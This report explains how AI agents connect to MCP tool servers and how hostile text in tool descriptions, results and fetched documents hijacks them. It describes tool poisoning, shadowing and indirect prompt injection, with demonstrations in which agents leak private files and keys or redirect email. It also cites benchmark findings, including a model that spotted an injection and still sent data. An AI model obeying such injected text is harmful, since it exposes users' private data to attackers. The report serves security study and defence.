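# AI agents and uncontrolled MCP tool servers: prompt injection, data theft and the limits of infrastructure controls

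## How an AI agent connects to outside tools

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox, query a database or change a file on its own. Developers get such work done by running the model in a loop. The model writes out an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next action. A model run this way is an AI agent, and the functions it can call are its tools.

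The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, or tool server, and any application that supports the protocol can in principle use it. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each combination of application and data source. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers built the protocol at the AI company Anthropic, which released it as open source on 25 November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025.

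According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers had in mind a single application exchanging messages with a program on the same computer. Agents now use MCP to reach mail, code, company databases and the web. Through these connections, the model reads text that outsiders wrote, and the calls it writes can send private data out.

### Adoption

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits (the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Of the 5 billion downloads since launch, more than 4.5 billion came in the past year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but recorded use has also grown. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*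 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026.

The supply of servers has grown too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July. In November, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) put the number of connectors available for Claude above 10,000. On the open market, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* showed 78,140 listed servers on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official MCP Registry. Measured demand is concentrated in a few well-known servers, and little is known about the many others. Ten listings account for about 65% of the installs that the site could measure. It found no install count for some 53,000 listings, and no registry publishes usage.

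In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American government and defence systems, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a 17-page guide for organisations that deploy MCP. It lists weaknesses, public cases and recommended controls. Its main finding is that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". The agency compares MCP to the early web protocols, whose loose design gave implementers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely. A later specification, dated 28 July 2026 and now current, tightened the login rules. Much of the NSA's criticism still applies, because the specification still leaves important choices to implementers, including whether to require a login.

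### Host, client, server and context

The host is the application the user runs, such as the chat app Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. Inside it, the host creates a separate MCP client to exchange messages with each tool server. An editor that connects to one server for an error-tracking service and another for the files on a laptop therefore runs two clients.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification, gives the host most of the responsibility. The host controls which connections exist, enforces security policy, obtains the user's consent and assembles the material that the model reads. Servers have a narrower role and are meant to be very easy to build. Besides tools, a server can offer resources, such as a file's contents or a database's layout, and prompts, which are reusable templates for working with the model. Servers can now also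 supply Claude with skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes this feature as a public beta.

All of this affects the agent only once it enters the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context holds the host developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the descriptions of available tools and the results of earlier calls. MCP standardises only how this material is exchanged. According to the project's overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), an application's developers decide how it uses its model and manages the context. Two hosts can therefore treat text from the same server quite differently.

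### One harmless request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a weather server and asks whether to take an umbrella in New York this afternoon.

Before the model can use the server, the client has to learn what the server offers, so it sends a `tools/list` request. In the main example in *Tools*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, the server answers with one tool, `get_weather`. The tool's entry, written entirely by the server's author, contains a display title, a plain-English description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts. Here the schema requires one text input, a location.

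The host merges the tool lists from all connected servers into one registry and puts the tool descriptions into the model's context. A simple host loads all of them at the start of the conversation, which uses many tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) when there are hundreds of tools. In an example from the Model Context Protocol guidance for client developers, the definitions alone take up about 150,000 tokens. The guidance recommends instead giving the model a small search tool to find what it needs. The host then loads only the matching definitions, which take up about 2,000 tokens in the same example. A description may therefore enter the context before the user has typed anything, or halfway through a task.

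The model then reads the context, which contains the user's question and the description of `get_weather`. It writes a tool call rather than an answer for the user. The call is a short structured text with the name of the tool and the argument "New York". The model itself takes the city from the user's question and matches it to the field in the schema, which is why the specification calls tools "model-controlled".

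The model's tool call takes effect only when the host acts on it. The host identifies the server that provides the tool and passes the call to that server's client, which sends a `tools/call` request. The host may ask the user for approval at this point, which the specification recommends but does not require. The server then runs its own code, perhaps querying a forecasting service, and returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. If the server needs more information, it can reply by asking for it, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

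Finally, the host adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model may answer the user or write another call, for example to get an hourly forecast. The loop continues until the model produces a final reply or the host stops it.

Since the July 2026 revision, each of these requests has been self-contained. Earlier versions opened with a handshake and maintained a session. A client now states its protocol version and capabilities in every request, so any copy of a busy server can handle it. The release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes this as an improvement in reliability and scale. The revision doesn't change the order of events in the weather example.

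Some hosts let the model write a small program that makes several tool calls. The host runs the program in an isolated environment and returns only the final output to the model's context. In an example from the Model Context Protocol guidance, an agent uses this method to search an hour of error logs and open a ticket for each distinct error. Thousands of log entries pass between the servers through the host, but the model reads only a one-line summary. This greatly reduces the amount of text the model has to process, but neither the model nor a user following the conversation can see most of the data that moved.

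### Local and remote servers

The weather server could be a program on the user's machine or a service on the web, which determines whose authority each call runs under.

A local server is a process that the host starts, typically from an entry in a configuration file. The two programs exchange messages through standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives to every program. The server runs under the user's account. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers, a file server installed this way can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. The user lists the permitted folders in the configuration, but in this arrangement the server's own code has to enforce that list.

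A local server that needs to reach an outside service takes its credentials from its environment, for instance an access key that the user pasted into the settings. The server runs on the user's own computer but may still send data over the internet. In its instructions for Claude, Anthropic assures users that an extension on their computer transmits no data unless its author explicitly designed it to, but most users have no way to check what the author intended.

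A remote server is a web service that many users' clients connect to over HTTP, the standard web protocol. Its operator controls the machine, the code and any logs. If the server requires a login, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) prescribes a version of OAuth, the system behind "sign in with" buttons. The user signs in through a browser and consents, an authorization server issues an access token, and the client attaches the token to each request. The tool server can then act on the user's behalf within the token's limits. The agent normally has no identity of its own in this exchange, so a call that the model chose looks like a call from the user to the service that receives it.

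Some remote servers, such as a public weather service, may require no login. An organisation can also give everyone one fixed key, so the server receives the same credential whoever makes the request. Claude's connection to a remote server starts from Anthropic's infrastructure, so a company that monitors traffic leaving its own office network would not see the exchange between Claude and the server.

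### Why the same request can lead to different calls

A conventional weather app contains code that sends a fixed set of fields to a fixed address. A reviewer can read the code, list every outside call it could make and test each one. The app may behave differently for different inputs, but a programmer wrote the possible branches in advance.

An agent has no such list. The model composes each call when the need arises, one token at a time. At every position it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. This draw is called sampling. If s_i is the score of token i, the usual rule is:

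p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The developer sets T, the temperature. A low value puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high value spreads it more widely. Each token drawn joins the text that the model reads for the next position, so a different first token in a tool's name can send the whole run down another path. Even with the temperature at its minimum, small rounding differences between runs on busy hardware can tip a near-tie the other way. (MCP documents also use "sampling" for an unrelated feature, now on its way out, through which a server requests text from the host's model.)

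Small variations in an agent's choices add up over a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes its most common choice 95% of the time at each of 20 independent steps. The chance that it makes the most common choice at every step is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

Lowering the temperature does not remove the variation that comes from the context, any part of which can shift the scores. If a calendar server is connected alongside the weather server, the umbrella question may produce a calendar lookup first, because the context now lists that tool and the user might be elsewhere that afternoon. An earlier remark in the conversation can have the same effect. In the NSA's example of a travel assistant, one agent links a request to an old email about holiday plans, while another treats it as new. The agency adds that an attacker can exploit this by preparing the context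 to lead the agent to an unsafe result.

A hundred successful test runs are evidence of how an agent behaves in the contexts tested, but the next context may contain a document that no tester has seen. The server's code, the credentials' permissions and the addresses the network allows do stay fixed for a given call. If someone knows which servers the agent is connected to, a reviewer can therefore put bounds on what it is able to do, even without being able to predict what it will do.

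### What makes a connection uncontrolled

An uncontrolled connection is a link between an agent and a tool server that no responsible person has approved, recorded or limited. Such links are easy to create. On Claude's individual plans, a user can add any remote server by pasting in its web address, though the free plan allows only one. Anthropic warns that servers added this way are unverified. To install a local server, the user edits a configuration file or drags a package onto a settings page. On the Team and Enterprise plans, only an owner or a member with delegated rights can add a remote server for the organisation, and administrators can restrict local extensions. These rules apply only to the organisation's accounts, so an employee can still connect a personal account to a work mailbox if the mail system permits it.

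Approving a server at installation also doesn't cover every tool it may later offer, because hosts discover tools at run time. A server's operator can change its tool list at any time. The server can notify clients that subscribe to such changes, and the host then typically fetches the new list and updates what the model can call, even during a conversation. The NSA found that servers users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without new consent. Some hosts also choose servers at run time, connecting to one from a catalogue only when the model determines that the task calls for it. The person who approved the catalogue may not have foreseen which servers would be used together.

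Combinations of servers matter because the model reads material from all the connected servers in one context and can copy anything it has read into its next call. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or look into another server. That separation does not stop the model from passing information between servers. In the umbrella example, the agent might read a meeting's location from the calendar server and send that city to the weather server. The user probably wanted this, but it gives the weather server's operator information from a private calendar, even though the two servers never exchanged a message.

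A description or result from one server stays in the model's context while the model decides how to use another server's tools, and it may influence that decision. Prompt injection occurs when an outside party writes such text so that the model treats it as an instruction.

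## How text from a tool server becomes an instruction to the model

Prompt injection works because a model has no separate channel for instructions. The host passes the whole context to the model as a single sequence of tokens. Ordinary software can track where each piece of text came from up to that point, but the model then has to work out which words to act on, and it sometimes follows instructions written by an outsider.

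### One sequence of tokens

Hosts label each stretch of text with special tokens called role tags, which mark it as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. AI companies train their models to give these roles different authority, and a model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. But a role tag is itself only input that the model weighs along with everything else, unlike a file permission, which an operating system enforces whatever the file contains.

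The arithmetic inside the model shows why. The first step turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's web page. The model then repeatedly updates each position in the text with a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it, an operation called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into a trusted and an untrusted part:

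h_c = Σ_{j∈T} α_cj W h_j + Σ_{j∈U} α_cj W h_j

Here c is a position that affects the model's next action, T is the set of positions holding trusted text, and U is the set holding outside text. The state at position j is h_j, W is a matrix fixed during training, and α_cj is the weight that position c gives to position j. Outside text enters the calculation whenever any weight in the second sum is above zero. Setting all the weights in that sum to zero would keep outside text out, but the model could no longer summarise a web page or use a weather forecast.

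Training a model to follow instructions adjusts the matrices that process every position in the input, so a model trained on users' requests can also follow commands in an email. Developers can't just train the model to ignore every command outside the user's own message. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual, and the agent should then carry out the manual's steps, but it should ignore the same steps if they turn up in an unrelated web page. The right response depends on who wrote the text and what the user asked for, and the model can't determine either from the steps alone.

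Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of the tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then labelled real users' chatbot messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's. The models' internal representation of who was speaking depended mostly on how the text sounded.

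Ye and colleagues planted commands in web pages and found that agents obeyed a command more often when the probes identified it more strongly as the user's. Some models ignored nearly all of the study's ordinary injections. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models recognising familiar attacks, which would help less against unfamiliar ones. The probed models were of moderate size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may track the sources of text better.

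### The comparison with SQL injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which text submitted for translation made the model GPT-3 abandon the translation and write something else. Applications at the time built their prompts by joining the developer's instruction to the user's text. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compares it to SQL injection, one of the best-known weaknesses of websites.

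SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless website builds each query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, for example a username. A visitor who types the punctuation that closes the username, followed by a command, can get the database to run that command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes the query with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the query first, then uses the text, whatever it contains, only as a value to compare with the stored usernames.

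Willison hoped for a model that would likewise accept instructions and data as separate inputs. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, but attacks through the data field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note calling such a fix "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber security, warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so engineers can enforce the difference. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and markers around outside text all try to add the distinction to a technology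 that lacks it. They can make attacks harder, but David C expects that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection.

Database engineers could fix SQL injection because SQL has a grammar. A parser divides a query into commands and values by fixed rules, and a prepared query sets that division before the values are supplied. English has no such rules, so "Forward this to accounts" may be a request, a quotation or a line in a story. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in a long family of cases where control signals and data shared a channel. Telephone networks once sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, which let callers forge the tones until the industry moved them to a separate channel. Changing the structure also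 worked against SQL injection, where recognising bad input had failed.

Trying to recognize attacks is unlikely to work well here because they can be phrased in so many ways. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, calculates that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens. Only a tiny fraction of these sequences are working attacks, and they probably cluster around a limited number of strategies, so filters can still catch many of them. The survey reports broad agreement in the field that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable".

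Pant and colleagues tried to prove this limit. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P_e = (1 − TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how far two distributions differ. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible observer is wrong 1% of the time. The embeddings certainly overlap, since both kinds of text use the same words. For the later states, which also reflect the surrounding text and the tags, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that rewording outside text, without changing its meaning, will never change which actions the model takes. Even that guarantee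 would not be enough, because a model could meet it by obeying every wording of an injection alike. The result rules out certainty, but says little about how often a given model will fail.

The proof doesn't cover designs that enforce a separation between the two kinds of text, for instance with different encoders or with ordinary software outside the model that decides which actions to allow. Researchers have also tried changing the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a method that rotates the embeddings of data, so that "send" in a web page starts out with a different embedding from "send" in a request. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. However, the rotated tokens still pass through the same layers as the instructions, so outside text can still influence the model.

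*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, because hostile data can corrupt an agent's actions without containing any instruction. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and someone has altered the account number on it, the agent follows the user's instruction but sends the money to the wrong account.

David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but on this view they can only limit what a confusable model can do. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language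 model.

### Where a server's text enters the context

A server can add text to the model's context in at least six ways. The specification leaves most display decisions to the host, so the last column of the table gives common practice.

| Entry point | Who writes the text | When the model reads it | What the user normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The server's author | When the host loads the tool, often before the user types anything | The tool's name or a short summary |
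| Parameter description | The server's author | With the tool description, and again when filling in a call | Usually little or nothing |
| Tool result | The server's code, often passing on other people's text | After each call | A full or shortened version, depending on the host |
| Resource | The server's author or whoever wrote the file | When the user selects it or the host adds it | Its name in a list, if the user selects it |
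| Prompt template | The server's author | When the user chooses it | The name of a command or menu item |
| Server instructions | The server's author | Often at the start, sometimes among the developer's standing instructions | Depends on the host |

Tool descriptions are the most exposed of these. The protocol sets no limit on their length or content. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of twelve frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The frameworks passed tool descriptions to the model word for word, and none contained a deliberate defence against hostile ones.

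A hostile server could also hide instructions in parameter descriptions, which a reviewer who reads only the tool's main description would miss. In the weather example, the schema describes the location as a "city name or zip code". The model relies on this description when it writes the call, so the server could use it to request something more private than a city.

Tool results, which can contain images and audio as well as text, influence what an agent does even when no one is attacking it. The Model Context Protocol's tools page recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its next call. In one example, the server reports that a departure date must be in the future, and the model should then try a later date. The page also recommends that clients validate results before the model reads them, but it gives no test for distinguishing a helpful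 correction from a hostile one.

The host decides which resources enter the context. It may wait for the user to pick a file from a list, or add files automatically based on a rule or the model's selection. A server can mark a resource as intended for the assistant and give it a priority of up to 1, which means "effectively required". According to Model Context Protocol, these marks are hints about how to use the content. Because the server sets them, they are not evidence that the content is safe.

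Prompt templates look safer than they are because the user chooses when to run one, typically by typing a command. Model Context Protocol explains that "user-controlled" refers only to that choice, and that the server still writes the content. Each message in a template has a role, either "user" or "assistant", and a host that follows these roles puts the server's words into the conversation as if the user had written them. Even a model that respected every role tag perfectly would then have no reason to distrust the server's text. Shaikh and Montaruli found no way to test this route in their frameworks, so it probably matters more in chat apps and code editors.

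The last entry point is server instructions, a general note on how to use a server's tools. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* shows that, under the July 2026 specification, the server sends this note in its reply to a discovery request. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), explains that a host may insert the note into the system prompt, where the developer's standing instructions go. Its author tested an honest note for GitHub's server that described a three-step way to review code changes. GPT-5-Mini followed the steps in 8 of 10 sessions with the note and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 9 of 10 sessions with the note and all 10 without it. The samples are small, but they show that a few sentences from a server can change which tools an agent calls. The author recommends that hosts show such notes to users and warns developers not to rely on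 them for security.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs gave the name "tool poisoning" to injection through a tool's description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test with the code editor Cursor. A hostile server offered a tool for adding numbers, with instructions hidden in the tool's description. The agent followed them, using the user's own access to read private files, including a login key, and passed them to the server along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window did not show the key.

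### Two kinds of attacker

In the Cursor test, the attacker ran the server. An attacker who runs the server writes the descriptions, the parameter notes and every result, and can change them after the user has approved the server. Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who can't touch the user's messages, the developer's instructions or the model. The attacker only has to publish a server and get someone to install it.

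A hostile local server may not need prompt injection, because it can often read the user's files directly. A hostile remote server gains much more from injection, which may let it use the agent to reach files on the user's machine and accounts whose logins only other servers hold. A local server can also use the agent to reach mail or documents that its own code has no password for.

The other attacker only writes text that an honest server later fetches. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack as indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could place text where a model was likely to find it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In one test, the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser acted on text in a web page that was invisible to the user. An attacker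 can also deliver the text directly, for instance by emailing someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. Greshake and colleagues compared a model processing such text to a computer running a stranger's code.

Many ordinary servers can carry text of this kind. Schulz, Martin and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer examined the 20 reference servers then available from the protocol's developers and judged that 16 could bring an indirect injection to the agent (*MCP*, 2025). The text might come from a web page, a shared file, a Slack message or a comment on a code project. None of these servers was malicious. Searching their code for hidden instructions would have found nothing, because the hostile text arrives later, in the data they deliver.

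Approving only servers from trusted authors is a reasonable defence against an attacker who runs a server, but it doesn't stop one who sends an email to an approved mail server. The GitHub leak of May 2025 began in a similar way, with text in a public issue report. Willison made the same point about a WhatsApp server, which can deliver a message from anyone who has the user's number. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) also argued that the weakness appears wherever a model has tools and reads untrusted text, so it is not inherent to MCP. MCP makes that combination easy to set up, since a user can add a server that reads the web to an agent that already has access to private mail.

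### How one server's text affects another server's tools

In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a hostile one that offered a tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description contained false claims about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it sent the message from the user's own mail account to the attacker's address instead. The agent never called the hostile tool, so a user checking the list of calls would have seen only the trusted email tool, and would have had to check the recipient to notice anything wrong.

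Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It requires only that the two servers share a context, even if they aren't connected to each other. Honest developers use the same effect. In one example from Model Context Protocol, a database server's instructions tell the model to save exported data with the file server's writing tool. A filter that removed every mention of another server's tools would stop some shadowing but also break useful combinations like this one.

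Tools with the same name cause a related problem. The specification calls for unique names only within a single server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. When Schulz and colleagues tested Claude Desktop in 2025, the model could call only whichever of the same-named tools had loaded last. A hostile server could therefore replace a tool for uploading files to GitHub and receive the files itself. Ordinary software can fix this by adding a server identifier to each tool's name, as the specification recommends, or by rejecting duplicate names, as Shaikh and Montaruli found the framework Pydantic AI does. Neither measure stops shadowing, in which the agent calls the right tool with the wrong inputs.

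An attacker who can only write content can also exploit a combination of non-malicious servers. In a demonstration by Schulz and colleagues, a user asked Claude Desktop to help review a tax document from the web. The user approved one server's tool to download the document and another's to save it. The document contained instructions that the attacker had written for the model. Following them, the agent used the user's access to read other files and sent their contents to the attacker's web address through the server that had fetched the document. It needed no further approval because the user had already allowed every tool involved.

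Checking servers one at a time can miss all of this. Each server's text may affect how the agent uses every other server, so n servers have n(n − 1) possible directions of influence. Five servers have 20 and ten have 90, not counting the web pages and messages that the servers bring in. A risk assessment therefore has to cover the whole session, including every connected server and everything the agent has read so far. Disconnecting a suspicious server partway through doesn't undo its influence, because its earlier results stay in the context until the host removes them.

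## How often injected instructions are obeyed

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates for agents that use MCP range from 0.4% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from how each team chose its attacks and defined success, though models also differ a great deal in how well they resist.

### A test of 9,720 combinations

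Besides reading the code of agent frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli attacked agents built with them. Their study, which they presented at a security workshop in November 2026, covered 9,720 combinations of 12 frameworks, 18 models from nine developers and 45 attack scenarios. One of the 12 "frameworks" was a baseline that connected directly to OpenAI's programming interface, with no framework between the tools and the model.

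In each run, the agent got one ordinary request from a user and could use two tool servers. An honest server offered five tools for handling files and exchanging data with web addresses. The attacker's server supplied the hostile text, in most scenarios through a tool description. A file in a shared folder contained a made-up secret. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran a stand-in for the attacker's web server, which logged every request.

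An attack counted as successful if either of two automatic checks found a match. One searched the tool calls the agent had sent for the attacker's address, the secret or an attempt to open the planted file. The other searched the stand-in server's log for a request that arrived during the run. If the model wrote a hostile call but the framework never sent it, the run counted as resisted. To test the checks, Shaikh and Montaruli read 1,259 transcripts, including every disputed verdict, and their judgments agreed with the automatic ones.

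The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. The evidence for these successes comes in three strengths:

| Strongest evidence of success | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the stand-in server | 255 | 12.1% |
| The stand-in server received a request, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent sent a hostile tool call, but no request reached the stand-in server | 1,371 | 64.9% |

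The secret therefore demonstrably left in only 2.8% of all judged runs. This figure probably underestimates how often a real attacker would have obtained private data. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs with the weakest evidence, the agent called a tool on the attacker's own server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 runs, the agent opened the planted file but sent nothing out. The share of runs with a real leak would be between 2.8% and about 20%, depending on how many of the recorded calls carried private data.

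Shaikh and Montaruli excluded 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 combinations that they skipped, mostly because four frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. The errors make little difference to the overall attack success rate, which is 22.4% if they all count as failed attacks and 24.9% if they all count as successful ones. They matter more for Claude Fable 5, the model with the lowest rate. In dozens of its runs, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. Counting those blocks as successful attacks would raise the model's rate from 0.4% to 13.5%. The lower figure is fairer because a blocked request leaks nothing, but the user's task also failed in those runs.

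A second run of the whole set changed the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations produced the same verdict both times. If each model had obeyed at random, at its own average rate, the two runs would have agreed on only about 70% of combinations. So whether an attack works seems to depend mostly on the scenario, model and framework, and much less on chance.

### Training as a defence

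The differences between models were far larger than those between frameworks. The table shows half of the models in the study.

| Model | Successful attacks | Judged runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
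| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Every model received the same standing instructions and tool definitions, so Shaikh and Montaruli attribute most of the variation to how much effort each company put into training its models to resist. The Claude results support this explanation, since the three newest models in the study failed in under 2% of runs, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 failed in 12.5% and 14.5%. But newer or larger models are not always more resistant. Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2, and more often than a much smaller Mistral model.

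A low rate may also mean that an agent handles tools too poorly to complete the attacker's task, or the user's. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model could complete the user's request without an attack. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, saw this problem with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model. It obeyed only 15% of the attacks that tried to run system commands, partly because it could not follow their several steps. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted attacks is more direct, because it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the hostile description as the reason.

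Following a user's instructions well and ignoring injected ones seem to be separable skills, at least up to a point. The recent Claude models are more capable than their predecessors and much harder to fool. This doesn't fit the "paradox of capability" that Liu and colleagues suspect, in which a model that follows instructions more faithfully is easier to attack. Their own results do fit it, since GPT-4o, then a leading model, obeyed nearly every injected instruction.

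A model can recognise a prompt injection and still obey it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 runs, but in four of them it identified the hostile text as a prompt injection and sent the data anyway. A monitor that searched the model's output for such a warning would have found one in those four runs, but finding it would not in itself have stopped the model from sending the data.

The 0.4% rate for Claude Fable 5 comes from two successful attacks in 465 runs. Even if the runs had been independent, which they were not, a standard 95% confidence interval would extend from about 0.05% to 1.5%. All 45 scenarios also build on published techniques that may have appeared in a model's training data, so the rate for unfamiliar attacks could be higher.

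According to Shaikh and Montaruli, no model provider guarantees resistance to injection in its service contract. Eight of the 18 model names they used did not specify a dated version, so the provider could later put a changed model behind the same name. A team that chose a model because it rarely obeyed injected instructions would have to repeat the test after each update.

### What the frameworks contributed

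Nine of the 12 frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was the direct connection to OpenAI's interface, at 25.3%, so the other eight were about as vulnerable as using no framework. This is expected, because none of them checks tool descriptions.

The three exceptions had mechanical causes. Pydantic AI's ban on duplicate tool names happened to block 14 of the scenarios, lowering its rate to 16.6%. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its tool-execution component rarely completed outgoing calls. The model still wrote those calls, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice. The framework smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as code, and training on ordinary tool definitions may not carry over to that format.

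The choice of framework can make a bigger difference for a single model than it does on average across all 18. The gap between the best and worst of the nine similar frameworks was typically about 10 percentage points for a single model, and it was 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. A developer who has already chosen a model therefore can't assume that the framework makes no difference.

Before publication, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft, which makes the framework AutoGen, replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the framework Haystack, expects users to vet a tool server like any other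 outside service, though it agreed to explain this better in its documentation. The maintainers of MCP's own development kit said that the host should review tool calls.

Each answer is defensible on its own. A general-purpose library can't know which servers a company trusts, and the simple description scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli wrote would have rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios. But together the answers leave most of the defence against injected instructions to the model, and the models in this study ranged from very good to very bad at resisting them.

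### Why other tests report higher rates

GPT-5.5 obeyed 12.4% of the attacks in this study, but in another benchmark, *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), 67.5% of attacks on the same model succeeded. *COPEX* tested nine models with 25 types of attack, each in five versions run three times. Across all 3,375 trials, 64.4% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 44.3% against Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% against Grok 4.3.

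COPEX covers much more than prompt injection. Attacks that redirect the network connection between client and server succeeded every time against every model, because the model never sees anything it could refuse. Attacks on flaws in the client software also always worked. Birhan and colleagues include such cases to show which failures a better model could not prevent, but they raise every model's average attack success rate.

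The results for hostile instructions in a file that the model reads are more relevant here. Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed the instructions in none of its 15 trials of this kind, and GPT-5.5 obeyed them in all 15. The overall score of 44.3% is therefore a poor guide to how well Opus 4.7 handles a document containing injected instructions. COPEX's names for attacks can also mislead. "Tool poisoning" refers to fabricated validation results, and "data exfiltration" refers to revealing the agent's list of tools, which is much less serious than leaking a private file.

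Measured success rates also depend on how attacks are scored. Ordinary software checked ten of the attack types for a specific event, such as a particular tool call, while a language model judged the other 15. When Birhan and colleagues scored the same six attacks both ways, the success rate was 76.7% with the software and 83.3% with the language model. A second language model agreed with the first on 84.2% of the trials it rescored. Differences of a few points between benchmarks may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

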